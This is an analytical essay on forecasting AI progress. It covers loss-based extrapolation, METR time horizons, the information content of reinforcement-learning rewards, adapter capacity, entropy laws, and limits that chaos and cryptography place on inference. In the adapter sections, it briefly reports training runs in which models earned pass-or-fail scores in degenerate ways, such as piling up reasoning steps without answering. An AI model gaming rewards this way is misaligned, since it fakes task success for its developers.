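Barnett listed the link between loss and ability first among the method's weaknesses, and suggested that forecasters might need benchmark results instead. Some early evidence supported the link. Another commenter had used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the losses of existing models and found that these losses tracked scores on the MMLU exam well. In 2024 Du and colleagues reported that models of different sizes performed similarly when they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold.

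Such a threshold is useful only after some model has crossed it. It also applies only to a particular data set, because the same model has different losses on different texts. Loss is a decent guide to ability only while the pretraining data stay the same, but the Direct Approach uses a scaling law fitted to web text to forecast the scientific ability of future models trained on different data.

Loss also has very little room left to fall. Forethought notes that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and that each step brought a very noticeable improvement. If OpenAI had trained all three as the corrected formula recommends, their losses would have been about 2.20, 1.99 and 1.90 nats, against a floor of 1.82. If loss alone explained ability, everything models have learned to do since GPT-4, and everything they will ever learn from pretraining, would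 have to come from the last 0.08 nats, which is less than the difference between the two published estimates of the floor.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Other forecasters extrapolate from the tasks models can do rather than from their loss. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating each model's success rate to the time humans needed. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Across successive models, this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

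*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the following estimates. The last comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
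| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Extrapolating to February 2026 gives about 5 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 10 hours if it doubles every four. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is close to the faster trend's prediction. The slower trend's prediction is only just within the margin of error.

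The Direct Approach would have been a poor guide to progress over the same period. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, it implies that the length of text a model can produce before a judge identifies it as machine-written grows by only 56 per cent a year. That is less than fourfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the time horizon grew about 180-fold. These are different quantities, however, and faster progress doesn't refute an upper limit on compute.

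METR's measure also has serious problems. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so it can no longer measure the best models precisely. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

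Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a more specific criticism, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. On real work, models manage much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. The length of task they complete with 80 per cent success inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This is good evidence that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two days of any office job. A biased measure can still show how quickly models are improving on the kind of task it covers, so the trend has some value.

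Forecasters also use indices that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released, so outsiders who fit a trend to public models could miss a change of pace.

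Forecasting a date for human-level AI from an index or a time horizon also requires a threshold. Forecasters must decide whether a scientist's job corresponds to a horizon of a week, a month or a year, just as Barnett and Besiroglu had to decide how many tokens a model must sustain. Trend extrapolation has the advantage of making short-term predictions that researchers can check within a year.

### How forecasts have fared

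Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
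| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described.

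Todd gives two reasons for the errors, neither of which involves entropy or loss. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise, treating a move from 2 to 4 per cent as small when it was a doubling, like a move from 10 to 20 per cent.

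This record favours people who extrapolated the recent trend, but it covers only one short period in which progress sped up. The forecasts were also closely related, since faster progress raises test scores, time horizons and revenue together. Anyone who always predicted rapid progress would have done well, but might do badly if progress slowed.

Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is a problem for the Direct Approach, which defines its target by economic change. In the tournament's follow-up survey, which defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15 per cent growth in world GDP, superforecasters gave it a 3.75 per cent chance by 2070. Epoch AI's model gave 53 per cent using the superforecasters' own predictions for spending and algorithms. The superforecasters have been too cautious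 about AI's abilities, but part of this gap comes from the Direct Approach's assumption, which Barnett also called questionable, that an economic transformation follows once AI can reason well.

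## How much information training signals carry

The Direct Approach leaves out reinforcement learning, but information theory still applies to it, because researchers can count the bits that each kind of training supplies. They have used such counts to predict that reinforcement learning needs to change very few parameters, which has mostly come true, and that it will make AI progress narrower, which is still in dispute.

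### A label and a score

In pretraining, a token to which the model gave probability $p$ can teach it no more than its surprise, $-\log_2 p$ bits. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and learns only whether it passed. If it passes with probability $p$, the score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits,}$$

which is never more than one.

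Suppose the answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and an untrained model guesses at random. Showing the model the right answer supplies 16.6 bits of information, while telling it only whether its guess was right supplies 0.00018 bits on average, because the guess is nearly always wrong and a predictable result carries little information.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a score |
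|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The middle and right-hand columns can't be compared once the model is usually right, because the middle column gives the surprise of one particular outcome, while the right-hand column averages over passing and failing. This is why the last row seems to show that a good model learns more from a score than from the answer, which is impossible because anyone who knows the answer can work out the score.

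For weak models the difference is very large. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has to improve tenfold four times to succeed once in ten, and for the first three of those steps each score carries less than a tenth of a bit. This is why developers pretrain a model first and then pick tasks that it sometimes passes. It also helps explain why programs such as AlphaGo learned so well from playing against themselves, since an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half.

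### What an update can contain

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With two passes in eight attempts, each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step or just a comma. If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

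*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) sketches a proof that such methods can't extract more information than the score contains. Each update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, so it holds no information about which answers earn a reward. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, the update therefore contains at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the scoring rule, even if it changes billions of parameters.

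The proof assumes that the model's text is independent of the scoring rule. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem solved in one go, but doubtful for an agent that runs its code and reads the error messages, because those messages also contain clues about what will pass. The proof also covers only policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO. Thinking Machines Lab points out that an algorithm that learned to predict its observations might get much more information from each attempt.

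### Bits stored per parameter

Comparing these bits with a model's size requires knowing how much information a parameter can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of imaginary people. A program picked each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists, so each biography contained a known amount of information, about 48 bits plus a few for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on these biographies and used how well each model predicted the facts to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored.

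The models stored close to 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could learn facts about roughly four million people. Reaching 2 bits per parameter took 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 binary digits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker at the start of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

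Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random data, which contained no facts or patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. They measured the amount memorised as the entropy of the data minus its code length under the trained model. As they added sequences, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters held 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

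*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on its own small transformers and got 0.78 bits per parameter. This figure and the two earlier ones describe what a particular training method achieved, so the models might be able to hold more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate a model's size to the number of facts it knows. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. That estimate is useful for forecasting how much a model can know, but not how well it can reason.

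### A prediction about small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number, $B$ is tall and thin, and $A$ is short and wide. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs only 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

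Thinking Machines Lab expected reinforcement learning to work with very small adapters because it supplies little information. Its run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplied at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that. Supervised fine-tuning supplies information with every token, so it should use up the capacity of a small adapter.

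The experimental results were consistent with this. On two sets of mathematics problems, training rank-1 adapters gave the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters when each method used its best learning rate. In supervised training, low-rank adapters matched full training at first and then fell behind, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, reports a similar match for reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with adapters and got results competitive with those of other reasoning models.

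This is one of the best results for any account in this field, because the expectation came from counting scores and parameters, with nothing fitted to the outcome. But the test was easy. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 6 million bits, about 19 times what the scores could supply, so it would still have been big enough if the count had been wrong by a factor of ten.

### Thirteen parameters

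*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which adds fixed random patterns to a model's weights and trains only the strength of each pattern. Many layers share the same few trained numbers. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training with 13 parameters reached 83 per cent, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

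How impressive this is depends on the starting point, which the paper gives inconsistently. The text puts the untrained model at 76 per cent, but the table of results lists 88.2 per cent for it and 76 per cent for a smaller model. If the table is right, most of the celebrated gain on GSM8K disappears. The results on harder tests are better evidence:

| Trained parameters | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | Average of six mathematics tests |
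|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and 196 gave 87 per cent of it.

Those 26 bytes are 208 bits. At one bit per attempt, the 90,000 attempts in the GSM8K run could have supplied over 400 times as much information as the update could hold, so this rate is a very loose upper limit on what the model had to learn. The paper suggests that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the gain, which fits this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, and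 they don't show how many parameters it would take to learn something new.

### Where capacity is not the problem

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters and other extreme reductions in trainable parameters severely limit reasoning. It compared more than a dozen methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason. The model averaged 40.5 per cent on mathematics tests before this training, 42.5 with a rank-32 adapter and 44.9 with full training. The main comparison used the same learning rate throughout, but Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters do best at about ten times the rate that suits full training, so a poorly chosen rate could account for some of the gap. It can't account for all of it, since DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, scored 46.6 per cent at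 the same rate.

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Raising the rank of an ordinary adapter could make the model collapse suddenly. A rank-256 adapter failed where a rank-64 one worked, although the larger adapter can represent every update the smaller one can. More structured adapters, with less than 0.6 per cent of the model's parameters, stayed stable and rivalled full training. The paper attributes the collapse to the pass-or-fail score, which the optimiser can earn in degenerate ways that bypass coherent reasoning.

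The most direct test of the bit-counting explanation is a Stanford course project. Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three kinds of reward: one score per attempt, one per reasoning step, and one per token from a larger teacher model. If the amount of information determines how big an adapter must be, denser rewards should require a higher rank. But a rank-1 adapter performed about as well as full training both with one score per attempt (55.0 per cent against 55.3) and with one per token (42.7 against 42.0). With one score per reasoning step, training collapsed at every rank because the model learned to pile up steps without giving an answer.

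Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the capacity hypothesis, but the experiment is too weak to show that. The test had only 100 questions, so differences of about five points could be chance. The runs were also short, with 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens each, or under 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has about a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits, so even the densest reward may hardly have filled it. A longer run with the teacher would be a better test.

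Counting bits can show that an adapter is large enough to store all the information in the scores, but training can still fail for reasons unrelated to capacity, as the collapses show.

### A million times less information

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) uses the same accounting to make a forecast about AI as a whole. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits late in pretraining. Reasoning models of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a score, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks need more tokens. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million per task, counting input and output, and Ord guesses that a typical attempt needs a million tokens of output. With one score per million tokens, reinforcement learning supplies roughly a millionth of the information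 that pretraining does for the same compute. The ratio gets worse as developers train on longer tasks.

Even this assumes a pass rate near one half. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, the model would get only 0.08 bits from the score for a million tokens of work.

Ord suggested that reinforcement learning has succeeded despite these figures, but that models learn a narrower range of abilities from it because it provides so little information. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, so a better score on one test came with gains in many untested areas. Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce fewer of these untargeted gains, and progress on targeted benchmarks to indicate less about general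 ability than it once did.

Ord cautioned that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may learn far less. He added that partial credit could supply more than one bit per attempt, and that information varies in value, since whether a task succeeded nearly always matters but the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely does.

One of Ord's checks fails, though, because it counts about 30 bits for every parameter, while the best measurements are between 2 and 4. GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ parameters and trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. Ord counts its parameters as about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which gives 3 bits of storage per token and matches the estimate of what pretraining supplies. With 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.36 bits per token. Smaller models keep far less. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter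 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which could have kept about 0.002 bits per token.

By that standard, the smaller model kept between 20 and 2,000 times as many bits per token from pretraining as reinforcement learning could supply, instead of 30,000 to 3 million times as many. This isn't a fair estimate of the ratio either, because it compares what a model can keep from pretraining with what it receives from reinforcement learning. But most of what pretraining supplies is unpredictable detail that no model retains, as the estimates of epiplexity also suggest, so a ratio based on everything supplied makes reinforcement learning look worse than it is.

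### Which bits matter

A stronger reply is that Ord's arithmetic is right but bits are not interchangeable. Pretraining provides much more information than a score does, but that information is about how to predict text, which is only indirectly related to doing a task well. On this view, a few bits from a score can matter more than many bits from pretraining, because all the information in a score is about what developers want.

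Suppose that a model solves 80 per cent of problems when it checks its work and 20 per cent when it doesn't, and that it checks half the time. Ten scores are enough to show, with about 97 per cent reliability, that checking helps, and always checking would raise the pass rate from 50 to 80 per cent. A worked solution of 5,000 tokens might supply thousands of bits, but nearly all of them concern the wording, and nothing in the solution marks the checking as the part worth copying.

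*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives a similar explanation for its results. In reinforcement learning, only the useful features of an attempt correlate with high scores, so the irrelevant ones cancel out over many attempts. Supervised training can't separate the two and has to store both. This fits well with the paper's finding that supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning when limited to 13 parameters.

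The argument also explains why reinforcement learning needs so few examples on language models when it needed so many on game-playing agents. Those agents had to learn everything from scores, while a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment. The same reasoning implies that reinforcement learning can't teach a language or a science from scratch, because scores carry too few bits. Developers therefore prepare a model for harder tasks with an intermediate round of training on text similar to those tasks, until it succeeds often enough for scores to be informative.

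This reply shows that capability cannot be read directly from a count of bits, since a 26-byte update can raise a score on competition mathematics from 3 to 16 per cent. It is a much weaker objection to Ord's forecast about breadth. If reinforcement learning works by precisely targeting a few bits, it should produce large gains on the targeted tasks and little elsewhere, as Ord predicted. The two sides disagree mainly about whether pretraining was different in kind from reinforcement learning, or just covered so many tasks that its gains looked general.

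### Has progress become narrower?

Mazeika and colleagues introduced a broad measure, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025, the same month as Ord's forecast. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

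That result counts against the expectation that reinforcement learning would produce models that excel at mathematics contests but do little paid work. Freelance projects are long and messy, and success means satisfying a client who would otherwise have hired a person. Progress on them was very fast while developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning.

The index result is weaker evidence against Ord's actual forecast, which concerned abilities that developers weren't training for. Outsiders don't know what they trained for, and a company that built practice tasks for twenty kinds of freelance work could get a high score through twenty narrow improvements. An agent could also average 41 per cent by doing some kinds of project almost perfectly and failing at the rest. The models of late 2026 differ from those of 2025 in their pretraining, their tools and how long they work on each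 problem, so we can't tell from the index how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In the same table from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each score only about 21 per cent. The gap between 21 and 41 per cent could reflect training aimed at this sort of work or just a better model.

A proper test would need two copies of one model, which could be small to keep the test affordable. Researchers would improve one copy's mathematics by reinforcement learning and the other's by further pretraining until both reached the same score, then compare them on subjects that neither had practised. Ord's hypothesis implies that the copy with more pretraining would have gained more in those subjects.

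### Reward and policy entropy

Counts of bits give ceilings on what a model can learn from its scores, but no prediction of how well it will do. A fitted law from 2025 does predict performance, using the entropy of the model's own output. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured "policy entropy", the average Shannon entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it works on the training problems. In 11 models from four families, this entropy fell steeply at the start of training while accuracy rose. On average, 73 per cent of the fall and 76 per cent of the gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. (The paper opens with a quotation from Max Planck about nature's preference for increasing entropy, which is an odd choice for a quantity that falls.)

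They found that accuracy $R$ and policy entropy $H$, in nats, follow

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy, so accuracy rises linearly as this number falls. When the model has only one option left, $H$ is zero and accuracy reaches its maximum of $b - a$. With made-up values of 0.2 for $a$ and 0.7 for $b$, a model would score 37 per cent with an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48 per cent with 0.1 nats, and 50 per cent with zero entropy.

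The law does not follow from a deeper principle, but Cui and colleagues can explain why entropy falls. Suppose a model gives one of two answers. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 90 to 95 per cent, the model's entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.29 bits. If training raises it from 10 to 20 per cent, entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.72 bits. The answers a pretrained model gives most often are usually its better ones, so training mostly makes likely answers more likely, which lowers entropy.

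In one test, Cui and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. Both constants changed smoothly with model size between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, so they suggest that developers could predict the results of training a large model from smaller ones in the same family.

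That is good extrapolation by the standards of this field, but it is more limited than it seems. Most of the improvement comes early, so accuracy is nearly flat over much of the range left to predict. The formula also relates accuracy to entropy, not to time or compute. A forecaster can use it alone to predict the ceiling on accuracy, but predicting when a model will reach a given accuracy also requires predicting how fast its entropy will fall.

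The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Cui and colleagues raised performance by restricting updates on the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most, which kept the model exploring for longer. They say the law isn't universal, and that groups using other models, or training data that the model didn't generate itself, have seen different patterns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings on whether lower entropy helps or hurts, and asks whether entropy affects performance at all. If both change during training without one causing the other, a developer who controls entropy directly could break the relationship, and a forecast based on the old curve would be wrong.

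## Limits on what any system can infer or control

The number of bits in a reward limits what one training method can teach a model. Information theory also limits what any system can infer from its observations, or achieve by acting on them. Some writers use these limits to argue that a superintelligence could learn a lot from very little data, and others to argue that even a superintelligence would soon reach them. The limits are real, but they also apply to humans, who are far below them on many tasks.

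### Three frames of a falling apple

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker, encoding about one bit per second. The people of a much cleverer Earth record 4.2 million bits in a month and a half. After years of work, they are left with two theories. One treats the bits as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats them as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Ten years later a second message starts, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory.

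Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its favourite theory. He accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But that limit is high, since twenty bits could single out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear that something is bounded, they assume the bound must be close to what they are used to.

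A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that nearly all of those bits are about the wrong things. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal puts the distance at a tenth of this, apparently through a slip in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than this. The webcam would show the two apples accelerating downwards and not towards each other, which is, if anything, evidence against masses attracting each other.

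Other theories fit the frames just as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in view. The evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from the slight bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software containing neither theory of gravity.

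Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would consider general relativity, while titotal argues that it would have no reason to think the theory likely. Solomonoff induction weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its program, so it includes general relativity before the first frame arrives. How likely the theory is depends on its weight relative to other hypotheses. If its program is 1,000 bits longer than one for "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate", it starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of that simpler hypothesis. More frames don't change that ratio as long as both programs predict them equally well.

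So titotal seems right about the apple. Yudkowsky is right that when the data bear on the question, people extract far less from them than the limit allows. His own story illustrates how much the choice of data matters, since 128 new bits were enough to choose between two theories that both fit the first 4.2 million.

### A cipher that forty letters can break in principle

Even if the data determine the answer, finding it may take too much computation. Suppose that somebody encrypts an English message with a secret 128-bit key. A letter chosen at random carries $\log_2 26$, or 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, so each letter has about 3.2 bits of redundancy. Decrypting with a wrong key produces gibberish, and the chance that $n$ letters of gibberish happen to read as English is about $2^{-3.2n}$. The expected number of wrong keys that give a readable message is therefore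 about

$$2^{128} \times 2^{-3.2n} = 2^{128 - 3.2n}$$

When an English message is encrypted with a 128-bit key, the expected number of wrong keys that also decrypt it into readable text falls to one at 40 letters and to about one four-billionth at 50. A single line of text is therefore enough to determine the key, but a computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A clever enough attacker might find a shortcut, since nobody has proved that practical ciphers have none.

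No system, however intelligent, can work out a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the encrypted text alone. The key is random and as long as the message, so for every possible message of that length, some key would decrypt the text to that message.

The falling apple is more like the one-time pad, because the missing information isn't in the picture. A provable mathematical conjecture is more like the 128-bit cipher, because it already follows from the axioms and the difficulty is finding the proof. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists several recent AI results of this kind, including a proof that solutions to a forced version of the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time.

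Yudkowsky's limit, like the 40 letters, is a limit on what could be inferred from the data with unlimited computing power. A real machine might infer less from the same data.

Estimates of how much data a task requires can also be far too high. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. The earlier estimate applied only to forecasting by finding a past day that closely resembles today. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how the weather changes, and it can apply what happened in one region to another.

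### How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial measurement is off by $\varepsilon_0$ and the forecast is useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow, and $1/\lambda$ is the error-growth time, in which an error becomes 2.72 times as large. Because of the logarithm, a measurement a billion times more precise extends the prediction by only $\ln 10^9$, or about 21, error-growth times. If errors double every day, that is about 30 more days.

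*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) expresses the same idea in bits. It divides the information a forecaster starts with by the rate at which the system makes that information useless. A billion-fold improvement in initial precision adds 30 bits, which extends the forecast by 30 days if the system makes one bit useless per day.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Because the disks are curved, the gap between two slightly different paths grows at least fivefold from one bounce to the next. An initial error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, by which time the ball might miss the next disk entirely. Quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball much more precisely than that. By the same arithmetic, someone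 who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, so a million times more precision adds only about nine.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling, because even a superintelligence can't predict a chaotic system for long, and intelligence is much less useful without better predictions. They accept that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path isn't. They also suggest that chaos in the human brain could make people harder to manipulate and brains much harder to copy in software.

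### What AI weather forecasts show

Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge that figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they used gradient descent to adjust the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, so that its forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at day ten by 86 per cent. In 61 cases run at higher numerical precision, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at day 33.

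The method needs to know the weather in advance, so these aren't real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim wanted to show only that starting conditions exist from which a month-long forecast would succeed. Even that is in doubt, because many of their adjustments to the starting conditions apparently made up for GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, at day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

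*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up, strengthens this doubt. Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, using low-rank adapters like those used on language models. Training about 90,000 parameters for each forecast cut the day-ten error by 86 per cent, and training only 1,536 cut it by 71 per cent. If fitting the model to a known outcome works as well as correcting the starting conditions, a good fit is weak evidence that anyone has found the true state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that these results make their earlier interpretation less certain.

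AI models may also be a poor guide to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, because their errors grow differently. In detailed physics simulations, the smallest errors grow fastest, so better measurements extend a forecast by even less than the formula implies. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack it. They trace its absence to the training data, which leave out fast, small-scale motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems, but not the rapid error growth that comes with such small-scale motion.

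Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something like a butterfly effect but stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its errors more chances to build up, so the missing detail may not explain the whole difference. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a simple chaotic system, where they controlled exactly what the training data contained. A model trained on the full data behaved more like the real system but predicted its large-scale behaviour about seven times less accurately.

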